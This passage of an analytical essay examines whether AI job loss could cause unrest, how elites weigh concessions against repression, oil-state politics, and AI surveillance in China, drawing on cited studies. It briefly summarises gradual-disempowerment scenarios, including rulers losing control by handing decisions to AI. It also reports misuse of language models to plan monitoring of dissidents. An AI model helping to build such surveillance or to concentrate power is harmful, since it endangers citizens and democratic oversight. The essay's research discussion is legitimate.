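Voth told the American Economic Association that unrest becomes much more likely without welfare for people who lose their jobs. A second study, *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020), supports part of this claim. It used New York Times reports to count demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents a year when government spending was rising, and about four when it fell by at least 5 percent of GDP.

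Bad economic times could cause both the cuts and the unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth also took economic growth into account. The table shows how many incidents their estimates predict per year in a country of 10 million people.

| Cut in government spending | Economy shrinks by 2% | Economy shrinks by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 5% of GDP | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 10% of GDP | 0.72 | 0.89 |

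A spending cut of 1 percent of GDP raises predicted unrest more than three times as much as losing one percentage point of growth. The link between spending cuts and unrest remains in the data since 1970 after allowing for changes in unemployment. In France in 1995 and Italy in 1994, most protests came around the time the government presented its plan to parliament, before people felt the effects. People seem to protest against an identifiable decision more readily than against a bad economy.

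To separate the effect of cuts from everything else happening in a country, Ponticelli and Voth also predicted each country's cuts from what its neighbors had recently done. The estimated effect was about ten times as large as in the simpler comparison, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

These results imply that the government's response to AI would matter more for unrest than job losses alone. If revenue from taxes on work fell, cutting benefits just as more people needed them would be more likely to lead to unrest than raising other taxes. Tax rises had little effect on unrest in this study. One exception is France's yellow vest protests over a fuel tax, which began in November 2018, after the study's period, and drew more than 280,000 people on the first day.

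The link between cuts and unrest appears only in democracies. It is stronger in countries with more telephones per person, which also suggests that anger is more likely to lead to unrest when people can coordinate.

### Resignation in Marienthal

The classic study of mass unemployment found almost no revolt. Marienthal, a village near Vienna, depended on a textile factory that closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village with a team of researchers in the winter of 1931–32 and published *Marienthal* in 1933. About three-quarters of the village's 478 families had nobody in regular work.

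The researchers recorded what people ate, how fast they walked down the main street and what they did all day. The villagers had more free time and the library had stopped charging, yet they borrowed about half as many books as before. Many canceled their subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper. The researchers classed 69 percent of families as resigned, meaning they kept their households going but made no plans and had few hopes. They classed another 23 percent as unbroken and 8 percent as despairing or apathetic.

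Marienthal is hard to reconcile with the economists' theory, because almost no one there had a wage to give up. It also shows that relative deprivation can shrink without a rise in income, since people may lower their expectations to match what they have. The decline of reading and political life there fits the view that revolt requires organization. When Austrian socialists took up arms in February 1934, after a government crackdown, an organized militia led the fighting.

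A study of one village can't settle the question. The researchers arrived well after the factory had closed, when any early anger might have faded. Most families had also received at least some benefits. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that unemployment leads naturally to revolt. Jobless people may withdraw instead, and would then pose little threat to a government that let them become poor.

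### Robots and the radical right

There is much clearer evidence that automation has changed votes in recent decades than that it has caused riots. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which occupations each person would probably have had before robots spread, based on the person's characteristics and local labor market, because someone who now works in a shop may have lost a factory job to a robot. They then measured each person's vulnerability by combining these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

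People with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration, tradition and social status. Anelli and colleagues note that exposure also raised support for the radical left, but much less. *We Were the Robots*, a 2019 working paper by Anelli and the same co-authors, found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and felt they had less political influence. A person who feels powerless might stay at home, as in Marienthal, or vote for a party that promises to overturn the system.

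Left-wing parties usually offer more generous transfers, so it is surprising that so many people turned right. Stanig suggests in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that the decline of unions is part of the reason. Later research by Anelli and others on 15 countries found that union membership fell more in regions with more robots. Jobs moved from industries with strong unions to industries without them, so automation weakened the organizations that might have turned the same discontent into strikes.

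Transfers may not prevent this kind of backlash. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) cites research finding that welfare spending did little to stop workers hurt by automation from turning to populist parties. One explanation is that people miss more than their pay. In Jacobs's survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, 20 percent of workers said they would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary. The offer was hypothetical, and some of them might accept a real one. Voth's argument that welfare prevents unrest could still be right, because the research Jacobs cites is about support for populist parties rather than riots.

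### AI and political attitudes

AI affects different people than robots do, and research on its political effects is contradictory. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* uses a patent-based measure of exposure in 26 European countries and finds more support for the radical right among exposed workers.

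The two studies measure exposure differently, and neither measures actual job loss. Many exposed workers are well-paid professionals who have so far lost nothing, and they may vote like other well-paid professionals. Almost all of the second study's surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT. According to Brookings, 62 of the 100 U.S. counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, so a backlash from American office workers might not resemble the one from factory workers.

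Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, found no significant link between expecting AI to take one's own job and planning to vote for a right-wing or populist party. Some people who expect to be replaced aren't worried. Among those who value their job mainly for its purpose, company or status, roughly half think AI will be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23 percent of those who work mainly for the money.

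In one survey, people who expected AI to harm jobs throughout their industry were much more pessimistic about its effect on politics. In Britain, they were also more likely to call the political and economic system rigged. Because people answered the survey only once, it can't show whether fear of AI causes distrust of politics or results from it.

In an experiment described in the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* (2026), Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs gave people in Britain and the United States different descriptions of the future. Those who read that AI would replace human labor trusted democratic institutions less, and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI, than those who read that it would create jobs. The effect of one short text may not last, but it points more to political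 withdrawal than to revolt.

### The opposition to AI in 2026

People did protest against AI in 2026, though, most visibly against data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In June the New York legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large new data centers, but it still needed the governor's signature. Seattle had recently adopted its own moratorium. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026), an article for a website that supports protest movements, cites an estimate that local opposition stalled or defeated more than $150 billion worth of projects in 2025.

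On 18 July a right-wing nonprofit called Humans First held a national day of action against 120 construction projects in 37 states. Its chair had predicted a revolt on the scale of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the early 2010s. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes a rally in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where several dozen people from different political camps chanted "We want water, not AI!" in heavy rain.

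Some disputes over data centers became more hostile. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that local officials have received threats and that police have arrested residents at public meetings. In September about ten people smashed windows at the offices of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed graffiti that included "burn the data centers". An AI company's building nearby was also damaged. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that American police have arrested scores of people who protested or defied local leaders at meetings about data centers.

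Activists broke into the construction site of a Microsoft data center in Amsterdam on 6 November. International Business Times' *Backlash Against Data Centers Grows. Protesters Broke Into a Microsoft Construction Site* (2026) reports that a coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centers had planned 16 protests across 16 countries for that Friday and Saturday. Three days earlier, several candidates who wanted to restrict data centers had won in the American midterm elections.

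The general public is uneasy about AI too. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

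### What the protesters object to

Job loss does not seem to be a main cause of the data center protests. A spokesman for Food and Water Watch, which supported the New York moratorium, told Engelfried that nobody wants to pay far more for electricity or deal with water shortages. Other groups in the protests work on climate change or forest protection, and they also object to the projects' size and how quickly they have appeared. The European coalition wants large-scale construction to stop until there are clear rules, but says it isn't against building data centers.

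These are the organizers' reasons, and people who join a rally may have others. Someone worried about a daughter's career might well join a protest about water. But workers who have lost jobs to AI, about 3 percent in the YouGov poll, are too few to explain the opposition. The AP-NORC figure also doesn't show that people are angry about jobs, because they can think AI is moving too fast for other reasons, such as its danger to humanity.

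A data center is also much easier to organize against than a slowdown in hiring. It is in one place, officials can refuse it a permit, and its neighbors already know each other. When a company stops recruiting junior analysts, it makes no announcement, and the people it would have hired are scattered across the country. This may explain why more people have gone to public meetings over AI's effect on electricity bills than over its effect on jobs.

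Strikes are different because the main complaint is often about work. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly to limit how studios could use AI. In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days over pay and automation. Both groups had a union, and their employers still needed them. People whom AI has already replaced have no work to withhold, so strikes are more likely before displacement than after.

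### How far this is from mass unrest

Most of the opposition in 2026 was ordinary politics, with residents speaking at council meetings, holding legal rallies, lobbying for moratoriums and voting. The break-in in Amsterdam and the vandalism in Montreal went further, but they involved small groups. A small group can do serious damage, and a single attacker could kill someone, but neither would show that the public is close to revolt.

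Mass unrest would mean large numbers of people repeatedly acting outside normal politics in many places. The Captain Swing riots involved more than 3,000 incidents in England and Wales, which then had about 14 million people. The same rate per person in today's United States would produce more than 70,000 incidents. The campaign against data centers has involved far fewer.

The campaign could still matter if many people do lose their jobs. It already has leaders and a network in both conservative and liberal states. Without it, displaced office workers would have to start with neither. Its victories also give people a reason to keep using elections and public meetings. If those stopped getting results, the same groups could organize something more disruptive.

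## Why governments share wealth or repress, and how automation could change the choice

A government facing mass unrest can give people some of what they want, or it can use force to stop them from demanding it. Automation could change how expensive or difficult each option is, and it could make rulers less dependent on the people they rule.

### Why elites let people vote

Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the task model, and the political scientist James Robinson explain the choice in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). They imagine a small, rich elite that runs the government and a large group of citizens who have no vote. Most of the time the citizens can do little, because a revolt succeeds only if they organize and the army fails to stop them. But a war, a bad harvest or a depression occasionally gives them a real chance to overthrow the elite. The elite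 can then use force, offer concessions such as redistributing income, or extend the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that extending the vote defuses unrest because voters can go on taxing the rich after the danger has passed. Promises of benefits are less convincing, because citizens know that elites have little reason to keep paying once the protests end.

Suppose citizens are strong enough to revolt in one year out of five. The elite promises them 15 units of income a year but pays only in the years when they could revolt, so they receive 3 a year on average. A revolution would bring them 10 a year after accounting for the damage, so they revolt. If they have the vote, they can collect 15 every year through taxes, so they don't need to revolt. The elite would rather pay 15 a year than lose nearly everything, so it grants them the vote. But if citizens could threaten a revolt every year,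 they could enforce the promise themselves, and the elite might never have to share power.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gives the same lack of believable promises as a reason harmful institutions last, in its account of the work that won Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize. This lack can also explain coups, because rich people who temporarily have the army's support may seize power if they don't trust voters to keep taxes low later.

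Elites extend the vote only if they would lose more by using force. Repression kills people, destroys property and can bring sanctions, as it did for South Africa in the 1980s. It can also fail and bring on the revolution the elite feared. But elites lose more from democracy in very unequal countries, where voters have more to gain from redistribution.

The elite's choice also depends on what it owns. Land is easy to tax and survives turmoil fairly well, so landowners tend to resist democracy and favor force. Factory owners need their workers' cooperation, so they have more reason to compromise. Owners of automated factories and data centers, like landowners, wouldn't need cooperative workers. But they could move new investment abroad, so they would have less to fear from voters' taxes. The model therefore doesn't predict whether owners of AI would be more hostile to democracy than today's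 business owners.

### Did the threat of revolution win people the vote?

In 1831 the British prime minister, Earl Grey, presented a bill to extend the right to vote and said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Speeches like this are weak evidence, because a politician who wants a reform has good reason to exaggerate the danger of refusing it.

*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) studied 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938. Because it is hard to measure how threatened a government felt, the paper looked at revolutions in other countries instead. News of a revolution abroad could encourage the opposition at home and frighten the government, but the country's own politics had usually done little to cause that revolution.

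One more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of nearly two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and of about 30 points in the long run. It also raised the odds of a major voting reform that year by 75 percent, which would turn a 5 percent chance into about 8 percent. The effect was stronger in countries closer to the revolution. It was weaker in more unequal countries, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts, though historical data on inequality are scarce.

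Aidt and Jensen also tested several rival explanations. Governments that needed mass armies may have given soldiers the vote in return. Being at war was associated with a rise of three to four percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but it didn't predict when countries passed major reforms. Education, the growth of cities and the number of influential liberal writers had no clear effect. Higher incomes and lower trade costs mattered in some estimates but not others.

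The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico have proposed another explanation, that much of the elite wanted reform for its own benefit. Politicians with more voters to please would have to spend less on favors for a few supporters and more on things like clean water. Aidt and Jensen allowed for this only roughly, by taking the growth of cities into account.

Something they didn't measure could still explain their result, but they estimate that it would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the things they did measure. They also acknowledge that revolutions abroad may have worked partly by helping reformers within the elite win the argument for reform. The threat of revolt probably helped to extend the vote in Europe, but this evidence doesn't show whether people who already have votes can lose them.

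### When repression becomes cheaper than sharing

An invented example shows how AI could change the elite's decision. The elite has an income of 100, and concessions large enough to prevent a revolt cost 15. The cost of repression has two parts:

cost of repression = running cost + (chance of failure × loss if it fails)

Repression has a running cost of 8, which covers police, soldiers and output lost to strikes. It also has a 15 percent chance of failing, in which case the elite would lose 80, so the expected loss from failure is 12. The total cost of repression is 20, and the elite makes concessions.

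Now suppose AI surveillance helps the police find organizers early and cuts the chance that repression fails to 5 percent. Automated factories keep running through strikes, and machines replace some of the guards, so the running cost falls to 6. Repression now costs 10 in total, so the elite chooses it, even though concessions are no more expensive than before and the elite is no crueler.

But AI could also make the elite much richer. If its income rises to 750 and citizens accept the same 15 units, concessions cost only 2 percent of income. The elite then concedes again, unless repression becomes even cheaper.

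| Case | Concessions, % of elite income | Running cost of repression, % | Expected loss from failure, % | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 15 | 8 | 12 | Concede |
| Surveillance and automated production | 15 | 6 | 4 | Repress |
| The same, with a much richer elite | 2 | 0.8 | 4 | Concede |
| A richer elite and a 1% chance of failure | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Repress |

Growth makes both options cheaper relative to the elite's income, because guards and cameras needn't cost more when their owners get richer. But the possible loss grows, since a successful revolt would take 80 percent of a much larger income. That is the main reason the elite still prefers to share in the third case. In the last case, surveillance works so well that the elite has almost nothing to fear, and even very cheap relief costs more than repression.

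The 2 percent figure also assumes that people will accept the same amount as before while the elite becomes 7.5 times richer. They may demand more if, as Gurr argued, people rebel over the gap between what they have and what they feel entitled to. If they insisted on their old share of the elite's income, the elite would again have to give up 15 percent.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Rulers share wealth not only because they fear revolt but also because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Carvalho argues that elites would stop paying for schools or a basic income, partly because AI would end that need.

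In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people earn them money or can threaten their power. A state funded by workers' taxes benefits from good schools, reliable courts and support for small businesses. If AI companies provided most of the state's revenue, educating people would bring it no financial return. Parents might still want human teachers, but that wouldn't give the state a reason to fund the schools.

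Drago and Laine named the problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have bad governments and poor citizens. They expect AI's effect to be worse because oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need human officials and soldiers. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 percent of revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

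In the past, new military technology has changed how much rulers need ordinary people. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research on the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had good weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, so armies came to depend on large numbers of foot soldiers. Power became less centralized, and inequality fell. Cheap military robots could reverse this by letting a few people control a large army.

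In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that ordinary people could lose their influence even if no elite set out to take it. Voting is the most visible way people influence a state, but the state also depends on them as taxpayers, officials, judges and police. AI could replace them for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival country. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain them. Protest would matter less to a state that could predict it and didn't need the protesters' cooperation.

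Soldiers and police are especially important because they can refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. In the invented example, such refusal is one way repression can fail, and robots that always obeyed would remove that possibility. Kulveit and colleagues add that the people in charge could eventually lose control too, if they left more and more decisions to AI. Drago and Laine are more concerned with a few people keeping power.

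*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. But AI depends on chip factories, power stations and international trade, and a severe political crisis could disrupt all of these before machines had replaced the people who run them.

The argument also has a gap. Rulers who no longer need people have one less reason to share wealth with them, but sympathy, habit or a wish for a quiet life might be enough to keep those rulers paying 2 percent of their income. Drago and Laine reply that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, and that a state which spends money on its people could fall behind its rivals.

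How far a state would fall behind its rivals by paying for relief depends on how much the relief costs. Suppose two rival states each invest 40 percent of their output and grow by 20 percent a year. One then moves 2 percent of output from investment to relief, and its growth falls in proportion, to 19 percent. After 20 years its economy is about 15 percent smaller than its rival's. That could matter in a close military race, but it wouldn't usually force a state to choose between feeding its people and surviving. If relief took 15 percent of output instead, growth would fall to 12.5 percent, and after 20 years the economy would be more than 70 percent smaller than the rival's.

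Relief might not become cheap soon enough. Drago and Laine also argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that growth fast enough to fund a basic income for everyone would come only with general-purpose robots, while AI could displace office workers much earlier. This delay is a serious problem for a universal payment, but a much smaller one for a benefit paid only to people out of work.

### What oil did to democracy

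Oil states are the closest real example of countries whose governments don't depend on their people's work. A few workers can produce enough oil to fund a government, so rulers can keep taxes low and use the oil money to reward their supporters. Political scientists call countries that live on this kind of income "rentier states".

The evidence that oil helps dictators is fairly strong. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reports that no country with a high income from oil and gas has successfully become democratic since 1960. An analysis combining 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduced democracy. The most consistent effect was to keep existing dictatorships in place, not to destroy democracies. Researchers still disagree about how this happens and why most other minerals don't seem to have the same effect.

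Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this research in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A weak government may be a cause of a country's dependence on oil rather than a result, for example if the country relies on oil because it failed to develop other industries. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they followed the same countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. They found no general resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they thought 45 had benefited or seen no effect.

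Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used Haber and Menaldo's data and agreed with them about the period before the 1970s. But after 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil-rich countries. Both groups became more democratic on average, so looking only at oil states hid how far they lagged behind the rest.

Their explanation is that rulers gained control of oil income in the 1970s. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments took over the oil fields or negotiated much better contracts.

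Who receives the profits could matter just as much with AI. The government would still need its citizens' taxes if companies kept most of the profits, but it could do without those taxes if it owned the companies or taxed them heavily. Taxing the companies could pay for relief, but it might also free the government from having to please its citizens as taxpayers.

Norway shows that oil money doesn't have to corrupt a government. Its public oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil. Similarly, Masi et al. (2024) find that income from resources such as oil tends to weaken a state's ability to collect other taxes, but not where political institutions limit the ruler's power. Norway still relies on its people's work for most of its revenue, though, so we can't infer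 from it what a democracy would do if it didn't need workers at all.

### Sharing money without sharing power

Dictatorships with similar amounts of oil have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, the rate fell from 263 but was still 109.

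Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they feel threatened. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, which gave him good reason to win people over. Other Gulf monarchies also built welfare states under the threat of revolt. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that fear makes elites generous, but it fits less well with their claim that citizens need the vote to make promises believable, because Gulf rulers have kept paying for decades without giving up power. Perhaps they still fear what would happen if they stopped, or perhaps they have so much oil money per citizen that stopping would save them little.

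Rulers can also use money and force together. During the Arab Spring of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new benefits and other spending, and sent troops to Bahrain to support its monarchy against protesters. A government with AI wealth could likewise pay people enough to keep most of them quiet and watch the rest. There would be little absolute poverty, but people would have no way to object if the payments shrank.

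Drago and Laine don't find the Gulf reassuring, because they expect AI to detect nearly every serious threat to a government and armed drones to make uprisings hopeless. If the sultan of Oman shared wealth because he feared an uprising, a ruler with those tools might share as little as the president of Equatorial Guinea.

### Voters, competing companies and pensioners

In a democracy the elite has already given up its monopoly on power and would have to take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is hard because parties, unions and other organizations have formed around elections and would fight to keep them. An elected government may also have more control over the army. Evidence from oil is mildly encouraging, since oil mostly kept dictators in power and did much less to topple democracies.

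Cheap relief would also make a coup less tempting. Suppose a coup costs the elite 45 percent of one year's income. Ignoring the cost of holding on to power afterward, the elite would recover that money in three years if the coup ended a 15 percent tax, but would need more than 22 years if it ended a 2 percent tax. Surveillance and robot soldiers could make a coup cheaper, though. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, no coup is necessary, because companies use their profits to influence politicians, and elections gradually matter less.

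Courts can stop a government from ignoring the law, for example by ordering it to pay a benefit that people are legally entitled to. But they usually can't stop a legislature from changing the law, and they couldn't have saved the larger American child tax credit, which expired.

Competition among AI companies could help by dividing the elite, which Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model treats as a single group. Rival factions sometimes seek support from ordinary people. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives passed a broader voting reform than the Liberals had proposed the year before, partly to keep their opponents from getting the credit. A government could also bargain more effectively with competing AI companies than with a single supplier that could set the terms.

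*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal structure in which AI systems would run many competing companies, each owned by identifiable people. Companies that wasted their resources would fail. The paper is mainly about legal responsibility for harm, and it lists oligarchy and gradual disempowerment among the objections the proposal needs to answer. Knowing who owned each company would make the owners easier to tax. But competition wouldn't give shares to people who own nothing, and Kulveit and colleagues see competition as one of the main forces that would push people out of the economy.

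Governments already support many people who have no economic leverage. Retired people can't strike, and few of them could fight, yet the United States spends about 5 percent of GDP on Social Security and politicians rarely dare to cut it. This is strong evidence against the idea that states pay only for people they need. But pensioners have some advantages, since they vote at high rates and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Workers might likewise support relief for people displaced by AI if they thought they could be next.

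Children can't vote, and the payments that halved American child poverty lasted less than a year. The two programs differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that votes can protect people who have no economic power. Displaced workers in a democracy could still vote, but those in a country without real elections would have no effective vote and no work to withhold.

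## AI surveillance in authoritarian states and its effect on protest

AI could make repression cheaper by letting a few police officers watch a very large number of people. Authoritarian governments have been trying this for about a decade, long enough for researchers to measure some of its effects on protest, arrests and welfare spending.

### What AI adds to older surveillance

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by the usual estimate, 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million. That was one staff member or informer for every 59 people. At the same rate, China today would need nearly 8 million full-time staff and about 16 million informers.

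Software can now do much of the work of surveillance. A Stasi officer who wanted to know who had attended a meeting had to send an informer or compare photographs with files by hand. Facial recognition can check a picture from a street camera against millions of identity photographs in seconds. In 2018 a police department in China's Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, according to a contract collected for *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). Other software links records once kept in separate offices, such as train tickets, hotel registrations and phone locations, and gives police a list of people to investigate. Language models can read and summarize messages, while older programs mostly searched them for keywords.

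Informers also make friends distrust each other, and some lie to settle a grudge. Cameras and databases are easier to ignore than informers. In research summarized by Rutgers (2022), the political scientist Xu Xu found that both digital and in-person surveillance deter people from taking part in politics. Xu expects digital surveillance to spread quickly because it is unintrusive and so meets little resistance.

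People still do much of the surveillance in China. Minxin Pei estimates in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that roughly 1 percent of the population informs for the authorities, about the same rate as in East Germany. Deng, Demes and Chen describe a merger of digital technology with grassroots organizations in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*. So far, AI seems to have supplemented China's human surveillance more than replaced it.

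### Language models since 2025

Most of the public evidence that security services use language models comes from the companies that make them. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a China-linked operation had used its models to debug code and write sales material for a monitoring tool. The operators claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

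OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to people connected with Chinese government bodies. Some asked for help with proposals for large systems to monitor social media conversations. OpenAI thought the users were acting individually, not for an institution. IT Brew (2025) adds that they had used ChatGPT for designs and promotional material, not for the monitoring itself. In *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), OpenAI reports finding more accounts, probably also from China, that asked for help with such designs.

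OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" aimed at silencing critics in China and abroad. The tactics included filing false complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forging documents and impersonating American officials. The work was labor-intensive even with AI. It involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, as well as AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of these tactics.

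OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products. A government that downloads an open model can read its citizens' messages without any AI company knowing, so OpenAI's reports probably miss the most important uses. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model meant to find politically sensitive posts, including a complaint about rural poverty. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported that China was developing models to monitor public opinion in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Neither source shows how well the systems work.

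### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Police buy the most equipment where they expect unrest, so a city could have a lot of facial recognition and a lot of protests even if the technology reduced unrest. The economist Beraja and his co-authors therefore tested separately whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition and whether the purchases reduce later unrest.

The study took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events automatically from news reports. It matched these to government purchasing records, which included about 28,000 police and security contracts with facial recognition companies. It then compared prefectures, which usually consist of a city and the surrounding countryside, in each quarter of the year.

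When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

A local slump or some other factor could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To isolate the effect of unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which doesn't depend on the police budget. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or poor visibility can affect whether a city has a protest too. An algorithm chose the most useful combinations from 18 weather measures. When the researchers used only the unrest that these combinations could predict, the estimated effect on purchases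 was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather might also affect purchases by harming the local economy, but adjusting for local GDP and government revenue hardly changed the result.

The study also used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduces protest. By the study's estimate, if a city's police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that would normally bring eight additional incidents would bring only about six, a reduction of about a quarter. In combination with high-resolution cameras, facial recognition cut the effect of the weather by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI that schools, hospitals and other public bodies had bought.

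The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, as the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The study also doesn't show that total unrest fell. In average weather, prefectures with more police facial recognition had almost as much unrest as others, so the technology may mainly have reduced peaks in unrest. It may also have prevented some everyday unrest, but the study can't measure this because police bought more of it where they expected trouble.

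Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition were not random, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may also have had more informers or better-trained police. Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations, including police hiring and earlier unrest, and none accounted for the result. The study's reliance on news reports from a country with censorship is another weakness, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

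Most of these incidents were also far from a revolution. Nearly half were threats, such as a threat to boycott, and many were local. A tool that prevents two incidents out of eight in bad conditions might do much less against a nationwide revolt, because police couldn't arrest everyone they recognized. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their evidence supports a smaller effect than the one in the invented example of an elite choosing between concessions and repression, where surveillance cut the chance of failure by two-thirds.

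Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of them were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in a similar place came from another public body. A likely reason is that police work gave them access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which they could use to train better software.

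Beraja and colleagues call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which unrest leads the state to buy AI, the purchases improve the technology, and the better technology helps the state control unrest. This counts against the hopeful view that dictatorships must become freer to innovate. However, the study covers only facial recognition, so it cannot show whether other kinds of innovation lost money or talent as a result.

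### Arrests in place of welfare

Surveillance could also increase poverty directly if governments spend less on people once they can identify their opponents. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) tested this in China. Suppose a town has 1,000 discontented residents, of whom 20 would organize a protest. If the police don't know who the 20 are, the government's safest policy is to provide something for everyone, so that the other 980 won't join in. Once the police can identify the organizers, arresting them is cheaper.

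Xu studied the Golden Shield Project, a national system that China began building around 2000 to help local police track people. Its first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a person on a watch list booked a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by the end of 2005, and roughly 280 had not. Xu compared how county budgets in the two groups changed afterward.

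| Annual county spending on | Change compared with counties without the finished system |
|---|---|
| Police, prosecutors and courts | 29 million yuan more |
| Welfare | 31 million yuan less |
| Agriculture | 10 million yuan less |
| Education | 4 million yuan less (not statistically significant) |

For an average county of 500,000 people, the difference in welfare spending was about 60 yuan per person, or roughly $8 at the time. Welfare spending still grew in the counties with surveillance, but more slowly. The increase in security spending can't fully explain the slower growth, because the combined shortfall in welfare, agriculture and education was about 60 percent larger.

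The project's next phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners in a database that draws on the work of human rights groups. The cameras led to roughly one additional political prisoner a year for every ten counties, on top of an average of about 1.3. Pilot counties also had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than they otherwise would have had. The numbers of welfare centers and schoolchildren didn't change noticeably.

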